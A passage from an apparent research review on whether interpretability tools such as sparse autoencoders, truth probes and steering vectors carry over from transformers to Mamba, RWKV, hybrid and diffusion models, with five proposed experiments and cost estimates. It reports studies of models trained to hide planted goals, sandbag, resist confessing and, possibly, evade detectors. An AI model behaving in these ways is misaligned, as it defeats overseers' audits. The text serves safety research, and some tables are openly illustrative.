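Scores like this need something to compare them with, since even two autoencoders trained on one model don't find identical features. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia, and with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed:

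| Pythia 160M compared with | What differs | Average match |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia | Training of the autoencoders | 0.81 |
| A second Pythia | Also the model's starting point and the order of its data | 0.76 |
| Mamba 130M | Also the architecture | 0.74 |

On this measure, switching to Mamba lowers similarity by only 0.02 more than training the same transformer again does. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched Mamba about as well as they matched the second Pythia. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 6 usually had its counterpart around Mamba's layer 12. A repeat with RWKV 169M gave similar but slightly lower scores.

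The difference in architecture may reduce similarity by a little more than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search for a match covered about 590,000 features in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia model. Searching more candidates tends to turn up a closer match.

The 0.81 can't be compared directly with the 30% of features that recurred in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, because the two studies count matches differently. Wang and colleagues also used an older type of autoencoder, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable across random starts than the newer type.

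None of these comparisons varied the training data. Both Pythia models, Mamba and RWKV were trained on the Pile, and Pythia and Mamba also use the same tokenizer. The table lacks a transformer of the same size trained on different text. If that model scored 0.74, changing the data would matter about as little as changing the architecture, whereas a score of 0.50 would mean that shared data accounts for much of the agreement between Pythia and Mamba.

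### Would untrained networks match too?

The features that matched best, with a correlation near 1, were typically very simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. Features for broader themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and scores fell in Pythia's later layers, where features are more complex.

Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythias, so architecture isn't the only reason for their lower scores. Wang and colleagues account for this by subtracting each feature's score against the second Pythia from its score against Mamba. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of architecture, but it doesn't remove the effect of shared data, because the second Pythia was also trained on the Pile. It also can't show how much of the 0.74 comes from training at all.

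Two networks could share single-token features without having learned anything. Each token enters a network as its own fixed vector, even if that vector is random, and the residual stream carries it to later layers. An autoencoder could therefore find a "dog" feature in an untrained Pythia and another in an untrained Mamba, and both would be active on the same tokens, with a correlation near 1. Wang and colleagues' lowest baseline can't rule this out because it compares individual neurons, which hardly match.

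Experiments on random transformers suggest that the concern is serious. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on normal Pythia models and on copies with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether it could use the description to tell which tokens activated the feature. Trained and random models often scored similarly, especially the larger ones. Scores fell to about chance only when a token's vector changed every time the token appeared.

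In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The near-perfect matches on single tokens are therefore the ones most open to doubt in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Some evidence also suggests that training produces similarities that random networks lack. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from two models by correlation, then checked whether the pairs were arranged alike in both, for example whether features close together in one were also close in the other. They found high similarity between the middle layers of several transformers, but very little between a trained Pythia 70M and a copy with random weights.

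That comparison uses few features, because only 2% to 4% of the pairs passed the filters, compared with 20% to 30% in the main experiments. The filters also removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, which are among the most likely to match in a random network. The result makes it less likely that all of the similarity between Mamba and Pythia comes from the tokens. But it is about how features are arranged in transformers, so it can't replace an untrained baseline for the 0.74.

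A match between two autoencoders also doesn't guarantee that either has found the features its model uses, since both could find the same easy features and miss the rest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in an artificial test with known true features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while still explaining about 71% of the variation in the data.

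### How much does the data matter?

Li and colleagues varied the shared data directly. They trained pairs of small models with the same architecture, including tiny GPT-style transformers, and measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If X and Y hold two models' activations for the same n inputs, after subtracting the averages, then:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the inputs the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other.

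In one experiment, Li and colleagues cut a text collection into 80 blocks and varied how many the two models shared. CKA rose with the overlap, including on Wikipedia text that neither model had trained on. This probably understates the effect of shared data, because two models trained on different blocks of Shakespeare have still both trained only on Shakespeare.

The training task also mattered. In another experiment, both models saw identical images, each containing a digit and a coloured shape, but learned to label different properties. Models with more labels in common had more similar activations. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports a stronger effect in image models. Networks trained on one task resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different task, and the task had far more influence than the architecture.

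Mamba and Pythia share their training data and their task, predicting the next token. They differ in architecture, which had the least influence in the image experiments, so their similarity is less surprising than it might seem.

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a test on recurrent language models. The researchers compared 43 models from 10 families, including Mamba, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. For each layer, they measured how much each of 12 linguistic properties, such as tense, affects the distance between the vectors for two sentences. They call these measurements the layer's linguistic signature.

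Release date was the best predictor of whether two models had similar signatures, followed by model family. Whether a model was a transformer, a state-space model or another recurrent model added little. For example, among layers at a similar depth in other families, the closest to layer 14 of Pythia 6.9B was in Mamba 790M and the farthest was in Qwen3 4B, even though Qwen3 4B is a transformer and nearer to Pythia in size. In a second example, the closest match to Pythia 1.4B was in Mamba-2 and the farthest was again in Qwen3.

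Shared training data is an obvious explanation, because Mamba and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, while Qwen3 was trained on a much larger multilingual collection. But Jalouzot and colleagues don't test this, and models released at different times also differ in many aspects of design and training. The study's sentences also cover only a narrow set of grammatical constructions. If shared data does explain the similarity, today's interpretability tools may have worked on Mamba partly because of that overlap, and they could work less well on a newer transformer.

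### What models inherit from each other

Models can also share later stages of training. Paulo and colleagues used the same chat examples and the same "Alice" and "Bob" questions across models. This helped to isolate the effect of architecture, but it also meant that the models had to represent the same behaviour, presented in the same words.

Synthetic text can have this effect without anyone intending it. If two developers use the same large assistant to write their refusal examples, both models will learn to refuse similar requests with similar phrases. A refusal probe might then transfer between the models because both learned from the same assistant's text. The rotation that mapped Llama's harm probe to Falcon-Mamba can't rule out this kind of explanation, since it shows that the two representations line up but not why.

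The link is much closer when developers build a new architecture from an existing model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made their hybrids by replacing some of the attention layers in Qwen3 transformers with recurrent layers. They kept the other attention layers and the original token vectors, feed-forward networks and output matrix. The recurrent layers started with the weights of the attention layers they replaced, and were first trained to imitate those layers. The 8-billion-parameter hybrids needed fewer than 150 billion tokens of further training, compared with 36 trillion for the original Qwen3 8B.

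Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, replaced the attention in every layer of Pythia 1B with a Mamba-like component and kept the rest of each layer. The new component's parameters came from Pythia's queries, keys and values, through an intermediate model with a simpler form of attention. After training on 10 billion tokens, the converted model had a perplexity of 14.01, close to Pythia's 13.86, although it did worse on some tasks that require recalling details from the prompt.

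A converted model probably inherits much of the original's residual stream, because the layers it kept already read and write information along particular directions. A probe fitted on Qwen3 might even work on the hybrid without a map between the two models, which is the most demanding of the four senses of transfer. That would be weak evidence about an architecture trained from scratch. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba don't have this problem, because their developers didn't start from a transformer's weights.

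Conversion could still make tools more durable in practice. If developers mostly build models with new architectures by converting old models, the new models will inherit representations from the old ones, which is a good reason to expect existing probes to keep working. That reason would no longer apply once a developer trained a leading model with a new architecture from scratch.

### Do different networks converge anyway?

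The similarity may not depend on shared training data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As vision and language models grow, their representations become more alike in which things they place close together. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog are very different data, but they describe the same world. If the hypothesis is right, differences in training data should matter less as models improve, and tools that depend on the shared representation should keep working.

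*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* argues that comparing vision and language models partly avoids the problem of shared data, because images and text overlap very little. This argument is weaker for vision models such as CLIP, which learn from images together with their captions.

Models' behaviour provides another kind of support. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tracks how closely models' predictions during training follow simple statistics, such as how often short sequences of words occur. As the title indicates, models with different architectures and training data go through similar phases. But models can make the same predictions by different internal means, so this is only indirect evidence about interpretability tools.

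The evidence on internal representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA and related measures can be high for unrelated data. In the simplest case, where both sets of activations are pure noise with d independent dimensions, CKA comes to roughly:

d / (n + d)

With 4,096 dimensions and 800 inputs, that is 0.84. Width alone can therefore make models look more alike. Reporting only the best match among all pairs of layers also favours deeper models.

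Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its activation for one sentence is paired with the other model's activation for a different sentence. They repeat this many times to find a threshold τ that few shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

If s is 0.70 and τ is 0.60, the calibrated score is only 0.25. After this correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity in larger vision and language models largely disappeared. The models still matched on which inputs were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For example, if seven of one model's ten nearest neighbours for a sentence about a dog are also among the other model's ten, the overlap is 0.7. With 1,001 sentences, the overlap expected by chance is 0.01.

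This correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that calibrating the best score across layers can by itself remove a trend, so whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, and argues that models converge on structure rather than exact geometry.

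Networks can also score as similar without any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 transformers on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture rather than learning. Part of it may come from the measure, because CKA can be inflated when there are only 800 problems and the activations have thousands of dimensions. If training concentrates the activations in fewer directions, it would reduce this inflation, and trained models could score lower without being less alike. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* used a different measure and reports almost no similarity between untrained networks.

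Usama and Chang also found that CKA fell from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 after the point where a probe could first tell whether the model would answer correctly. This suggests that models encode a question in similar ways but produce their answers differently. If so, a probe for harmful prompts should transfer between models more easily than a tool that targets how a model decides what to say. But their more direct evidence is weak. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another would answer correctly with 66% accuracy, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%.

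*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that we can't say whether representations have converged without specifying which differences to ignore. With few enough inputs, a flexible linear map can make almost any two models agree, while requiring all distances to match exactly would rule out nearly every pair. The choice of which differences to ignore also determined whether the refusal direction seemed to carry over from Llama to Falcon-Mamba.

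The dispute has limited relevance to many tools. A probe that researchers fit afresh on each model can work even if the models' geometries differ, as long as each model represents the concept clearly. Agreement about neighbours gives some reason to expect clear representation, since it suggests that both models group similar inputs together. A probe carried over from an older model needs much more agreement, and there is still little evidence that models converge that much.

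### Will future models share today's data?

In practice, future models will probably learn from much of the same text, because Wikipedia, public code and old web pages will still exist and developers have little reason to leave them out. Comparisons between models trained on matched data would then be closer to real conditions than they first appear. This is a reasonable reply to the objection for tools that detect concepts a model learns from ordinary text, such as whether a request concerns weapons.

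Shared training data is a much weaker explanation for behaviour that comes from later training. Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors did much worse on models that the team had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it, even though these models had the same original training text as the versions on which the detectors worked.

The reply also fails if future models learn mainly by trial and error, from their own outputs or in simulated environments. Their training data would have little in common with the Pile, and they would no longer be learning only to predict the next token. The image experiments suggest that a new task could change representations more than a new architecture does. A different tokenizer would matter too, because it would remove many of the single-token features that gave Wang and colleagues their best matches.

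Outsiders often can't tell how much training data two models share. Jalouzot and colleagues used release date partly because they couldn't easily find out what kinds of data their 43 models were trained on.

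## Which experiments would settle the question?

Five experiments would settle most of the open questions. In one, researchers would train models themselves to separate the effects of architecture and data. The two experiments that would yield the most information for their cost don't involve training any language models from scratch.

### What counts as survival?

Almost any tool will survive a change of architecture if researchers put enough work into it. It therefore helps to distinguish three grades of survival:

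| Grade | What researchers may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use without change | Nothing, including the fitted weights and the threshold | No clear success on a separately trained model. Llama's refusal direction was useless on Falcon-Mamba without a map |
| Re-estimation with the same recipe | Only the numbers that the recipe fits to each model | Harm probes on Falcon-Mamba |
| Redesign | What the tool reads or edits, or the rules for choosing layers, strengths and thresholds | The substitute for attention knock-out in Mamba |

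The most sensible standard for durability is whether a method works after re-estimation on the new model. Requiring it to work unchanged is too strict for separately trained models, which rarely share directions. Allowing a redesign is too lenient, and some redesigns take far more work than others. Choosing layers by a new rule might take an afternoon, while inventing a dictionary for recurrent memory might take months. Every experiment should therefore record how many hours the adaptation took.

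For a detector, the pass mark can use D, the share of bad cases it catches when it raises false alarms on 1% of good ones. A useless detector would still catch 1%, so:

retention = (D_new − 0.01) / (D_old − 0.01)

D_old is measured on a matched transformer. If a probe detects 81% of lies in the transformer and 65% in the new model, its retention is 65/81, or about 0.80. A reasonable pass mark would be at least 0.80 after re-estimating the tool with the same recipe. That threshold is a judgement, and others would be defensible if researchers fixed them before seeing the results. The tool should also beat the best method that uses only the model's text or output probabilities, since otherwise there is little reason to read the internals. For steering, D would be the largest change in behaviour achieved before the text starts to degrade.

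AUROC alone is not enough, because it doesn't measure how well a particular threshold works. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, one probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. The probe often scored lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chat answers did little better than guessing. They also repeated an earlier deception study that had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected the code that set the threshold, the figure was 73.2%.

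Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate also requires many honest examples. Ten false alarms in 1,000 examples give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. With only 100 examples, the estimate would rest on a single false alarm.

### Crossing architecture with training data

This experiment would train transformers, purely recurrent models and hybrids on each of two corpora, with five random seeds per combination, for a total of 30 models. A suitable scale is 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 36 models at that scale and another 36 at 340 million parameters. These models cover six types of recurrent layer and several ratios of recurrence to attention, but only one corpus.

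The two corpora should come from different kinds of source, such as web pages for one and books and scientific papers for the other, rather than from two halves of one web crawl. Both must also cover the facts in the test questions, or a low score could simply mean the model doesn't know the answer.

Researchers would then fine-tune each model on the "Alice" and "Bob" questions and fit a truth probe to it. The original version of that test worked with transformers as small as 410 million parameters, so these models should be large enough. Fresh probes show whether the method survives. To see whether the models share a representation, researchers would also take a probe from a transformer trained on corpus A and carry it to the other models with a rotation. These AUROC figures are invented:

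| Model receiving the probe | Trained on corpus A | Trained on corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (another seed) | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Hybrid | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent | 0.89 | 0.73 |

Changing only the architecture from transformer to recurrent costs 0.03 (0.92 − 0.89). Changing only the data costs 0.08 (0.92 − 0.84). If the two losses simply added up, the recurrent model trained on corpus B would score 0.81. It scores 0.73, and the difference is the interaction:

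interaction = 0.73 − 0.89 − 0.84 + 0.92 = −0.08

In this example, a study of models trained on the same text would find a loss of 0.03 and conclude that architecture barely affected the probe. But when the architecture and the training text both change, the loss is 0.19. For the hybrid, the interaction is only −0.01, so the matched comparison would be a fair guide to the effect of architecture when the text also changes.

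Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. With five seeds per combination, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.027, so −0.08 would be about three standard errors from zero. With one seed the standard error is 0.06, and the same result could easily be chance. In Boesch and Wee's recall experiments, training runs tended either to succeed or to fail completely. One recipe succeeded with 1 of 10 seeds, and a version that gradually increased the distance between a fact and the question succeeded with 7 of 10. For such results, the share of successful runs is more informative than the average score.

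Small losses throughout the table would mean that the tool still works well when both the architecture and the data change, at least in models of this size. If the data effect were the largest, much of the earlier success on Mamba would probably be due to the Pile, and a new training corpus would threaten the tools more than a new architecture would. If fresh probes worked everywhere but carried probes didn't, the method would be durable, but the probes would have to be retrained for each new model.

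A large architecture effect would still leave the cause unclear, because a Mamba layer differs from a transformer layer in several ways. A few extra Mamba models without the convolution would help show which part matters.

### Does the gap grow with size?

Much of the training for this experiment has already happened. For *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, all with the same data and optimiser settings. The recurrent layers are a variant of Gated DeltaNet, and the hybrid has three of them for every attention layer.

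The experiments could also use a larger pair, the transformer Olmo 3 7B and the hybrid Olmo Hybrid 7B. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the hybrid in March 2026, and its *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) links to the models and the data. Their later training stages differ, including in the data mixture and the treatment of token positions, so the cleanest comparison would use versions from the end of pretraining. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* page offers many intermediate checkpoints.

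Models trained on equal amounts of data can still differ in ability. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid matched the transformer's prediction error on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer. If a probe works better on the hybrid, that might be because the hybrid is the better model. Researchers should therefore compare the pair twice, once after training on the same number of tokens and once at the same prediction error.

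Researchers would run the same probes and steering methods on every pair and estimate how much the gap changes with each doubling of model size. If only the five model sizes with at least 370 million parameters can do the tasks, and the gap at each size has a standard error of 0.02, the 95% interval for the change per doubling would be about ±0.012. For the total change projected from 7 billion to 400 billion parameters, which is nearly six doublings, the interval would be ±0.07. That is precise enough to distinguish a stable gap from one that would make a detector useless.

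The 7-billion-parameter pair would supply about 70% of the information about the trend because it is so far from the others in size. One unusual training run at that size could create a false trend or hide a real one. There is also no purely recurrent model of that size to complete the comparison.

Converted models would extend these experiments to larger sizes with relatively little compute. Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted Qwen3 transformers into hybrids with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and gave the larger transformer the same further training. A converted hybrid shares many weights with its original transformer, which makes it easier for a tool to work on both. Success on both would therefore be weak evidence that the tool is durable, while failure on the hybrid would count strongly against it.

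If the gap stays flat, existing results from small models become much better evidence about large ones. If it grows, a pass at 1 billion parameters will be weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger, and researchers will have to test tools on models close in size to the ones they want to study.

### Predicting the failures first

Researchers could run a fixed panel of methods on models that already exist, after writing down how likely each method is to pass. For a hybrid compared with its matched transformer, the forecasts might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

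| Method | Forecast chance of passing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probe on the residual stream | 95% | Has worked on every architecture tested at 7B |
| Steering with a direction from the layer output | 75% | Works if the model already shows the behaviour |
| Steering with a direction from the residual stream | 40% | Often fails at ordinary strengths |
| Patching only the token that matters in the transformer | 30% | Convolutions can delay information by a token |
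| Backdoor detector that reads only attention | 20% | Misses the recurrent state |
| Memory dictionary built for another update rule | 10% | Its entries have the wrong form |

A simple way to score a forecast is:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A 95% forecast costs 0.0025 if the method passes and about 0.90 if it fails. Always forecasting 50% costs 0.25 every time, and always forecasting the average pass rate gives a somewhat harder benchmark.

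Kale and colleagues show that this approach is practical. They fixed their classification rules and constants in advance and ran the same patching test on twelve models. They tested only models that could answer at least 60% of the unmodified prompts, so a weak model would not count as a failure of the tool. The panel should have a similar entry rule. Without one, Codestral Mamba would count against refusal steering even though it rarely refuses anything.

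The models should cover the main kinds of recurrent layer. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Qwen and Kimi models use Gated DeltaNet, while Granite and Nemotron use Mamba layers. A reasonable set would be one Gated DeltaNet hybrid, one Mamba hybrid, the Olmo pair, Falcon-Mamba 7B and RWKV.

The experiment succeeds if the forecasts are accurate, even if many of the tools fail. Researchers could then use a new architecture's published design to predict which tools will need work before anyone trains a large model with it. If the forecasts were no better than guessing the average pass rate, researchers would not know what the tools depend on, and past successes would be a poor guide to future ones.

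### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a secret behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* summarises two audits from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward. In the other, auditors who could only read and write text failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

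Because people are slow and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and hostility to AI regulation. To plant each one, they fine-tuned the model either on 6,000 chats, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then collected prompts that made the model confess and used one of two methods to train it not to. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confession give 56 models.

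The auditing agent could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second model judged whether any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to continue and did not read any activations.

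Tools that read or changed activations helped much less. On the models that learned from documents and had weaker training against confession, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The agent sometimes ignored useful evidence or followed false leads. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have.

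An audit across architectures would plant the same behaviours in Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, with perhaps ten cases each of deception, backdoors and hidden goals. A second pair, Qwen3 32B and its converted hybrid, would guard against the possibility that 7-billion-parameter models are too weak to hold a hidden goal. The quantity to compare is the benefit of a tool:

uplift = success with the tool − success with chat alone

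*AuditBench* has no clean models, so its success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one. The new audit should add about 100 models per architecture with harmless fine-tuning, and compare detection rates at a threshold that wrongly flags five of them. Researchers would first adapt each tool on separate development models and record how many hours this takes. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly set aside 12 of their models for developing tools.

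The small uplift on transformers is a serious problem for this design. With one tool and 16 runs on each of 14 models, the difference between the uplifts on two architectures would have a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, as large as the average uplift in the most favourable case. The audit should therefore start with tools that clearly help on transformers. One candidate is the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On a model with a planted hostility to AI regulation, it raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 14 of 16. Because this was one of the best cases, researchers would first need to confirm the effect on new behaviours.

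Experiments also need to check that the model holds the planted belief. A model trained to deny that it knows the user's gender is lying only if it believes something about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested this with tasks that depend on the user's gender without asking about it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French. Their models based on Qwen 3.6 27B used the planted gender in 78% of such cases. An older model, trained to believe that the user was female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

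A probe's results can also depend on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to users of a free service. At a 2% false-alarm rate, their probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers. It flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal to free users, so an auditor who tested only the free service would have cleared the model. The probe may have flagged so few because the model has no such goal in that context.

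If a tool's uplift is similar on both architectures and adapting it takes only days, the tool would be durable in the way that matters most for safety. If the uplift disappears on the hybrid, probes that do well on labelled lies would offer little reassurance that unknown goals can be found. Even a success might not extend to real misbehaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model, and that it is unclear whether the uplift carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

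### Freezing a tool before the architecture exists

All the other experiments use architectures that researchers already know, and the researchers may have adjusted their tools to suit those architectures. A prospective test would remove this advantage by having researchers publish the tool's code, training examples, rules for choosing layers and thresholds, and pass mark before they see the architecture it will be tested on. An outside group would keep the test questions secret.

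The team would also define in advance what counts as a new architecture, so that it could not later skip awkward cases. For example, it could count the next five open models with at least 7 billion parameters whose layers mix tokens, or combine their outputs, in a way that no earlier model of that size had used. When such a model appeared, the outside group would try the tool without changes, then re-estimate it with the frozen recipe. The team could redesign the tool only after that, and it would record the hours spent. Developers of closed models could run the same package privately and publish only the scores.

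Results on Kimi K3 suggest what the test might find. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran their probes on K3, extending the deception experiments on hybrids to 2.8 trillion parameters. On the larger Qwen and Nemotron models, four kinds of probe detected hidden side tasks about equally well. On K3, a set of simple linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89, while two more complex probes that combine many layers and tokens reached 0.98. A team that had frozen only the simple version would have recorded a noticeable drop.

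K3's unusual residual stream could be the cause, but K3 also differs from the other models in size and training. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on K3 still flagged more of the bad actions than K3 did when monitoring the transcripts. But the team could compare all four probes after seeing the results, so this was not a prospective test.

The strongest available evidence of durability would be a tool that passed on several new architectures after re-estimation. Four passes would not rule out a high failure rate, but because the architectures were new, nobody could have picked the tool to suit them. Repeated failures that took only a few hours to fix would suggest that tools need routine maintenance. If the fixes took months, a developer could deploy a new kind of model long before anyone had a working way to examine it.

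### Costs and priorities

The published cost of Olmo Hybrid gives a rough price for new training. Lambda's *Open model, open metrics* reports that 512 Nvidia B200 processors (GPUs) took 6.19 days to train the 7-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens. That is about 76,000 GPU-hours. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to both parameters and tokens, so:

GPU-hours ≈ 76,000 × (parameters / 7 billion) × (tokens / 3 trillion)

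A model with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens needs about 470 GPU-hours, and the 30 models of the crossed experiment need about 14,000. Small models use the hardware less efficiently, so the real figures could be two or three times higher. In order of what the experiments would teach per unit of cost, a sensible ranking is:

| Rank | Experiment | New training | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|---|
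| 1 | Panel with written forecasts | No new language models | Months |
| 2 | Frozen tool | No new language models | Years, mostly waiting |
| 3 | Matched pairs at several sizes | None to 3,700 GPU-hours | Months |
| 4 | Architecture crossed with data | About 14,000 GPU-hours | Up to a year |
| 5 | Blind audits | Light fine-tuning of hundreds of models | A year or more |

The panel comes first because it uses open models and would show which tools are worth freezing. Training dictionaries would take the most compute. Barez and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders, an elaborate kind of dictionary, can take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a 9-billion-parameter model. Once the panel exists, freezing it takes almost no extra work, and any new architecture that appears before the freeze can't be used for the test.

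The size comparison would need little compute if researchers could use the small models that Merrill and colleagues have already trained. Retraining all three architectures at all seven sizes would take about 3,700 GPU-hours. Training the missing 7-billion-parameter purely recurrent model would take about 76,000 GPU-hours, more than five times as many as the crossed experiment, so it should wait until the smaller models show a trend worth checking.

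Blind audits are the closest to what safety work needs, but they come last because they take a lot of labour and interpretability tools have given only a small uplift on transformers. *AuditBench* alone involved nearly 12,000 runs of the auditing agent. The audits would rank higher if someone found an interpretability tool that reliably helped on transformers, because they could then test whether that benefit carries over to other architectures.

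### Harder cases and what no test can cover

Diffusion language models are a useful harder test because they don't predict text left to right, and open ones already exist. Researchers could run a probe for harmful answers when the model has filled in a quarter, half and all of the hidden positions, and measure how early the probe reaches its pass mark. A warning that arrives only with the finished answer is less useful. They could also compare unmodified tools with the adapted ones in *DLM-Scope* and *Steering Without Breaking*. The backdoor results on these models suggest that at least some tools will need redesign.

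Diffusion models can also use recurrent layers. Boesch and Wee cite earlier work in which Mamba-based diffusion models matched transformer-based ones, and another diffusion model built on RWKV. Researchers could therefore test each combination of layer type and text generation method, as they would with architecture and training data. That would show whether interpretability tools depend more on attention or on left-to-right prediction.

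Looped models would also test the assumption that each layer acts once on each token, because they pass a token through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next one. If the block runs eight times, a steering vector inside it would be added eight times, so a strength that worked in an ordinary model could be far too high. A probe might also work on the second pass but fail on the eighth, because the same layer could be computing something different by then. The panel could include tests of both predictions on any looped model with open weights.

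Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues both relied on written reasoning to confirm that denials were lies, so models that reason in vectors nobody can read would undermine their tests. Researchers would have to rely on indirect tasks, such as the French translation, to establish what such a model believed.

Verification is also circular in a way that better engineering can't fix. To prove that a model believes something it denies, researchers need some way to detect the lie, so every verified test set contains only lies that at least one method can already catch and leaves out the hardest ones.

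The five experiments also don't include models that have learned to evade the tools. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models might learn to spread or disguise information once such tools are in use. Researchers could imitate this by training models against a detector, but this would test only the forms of evasion that the training produced.
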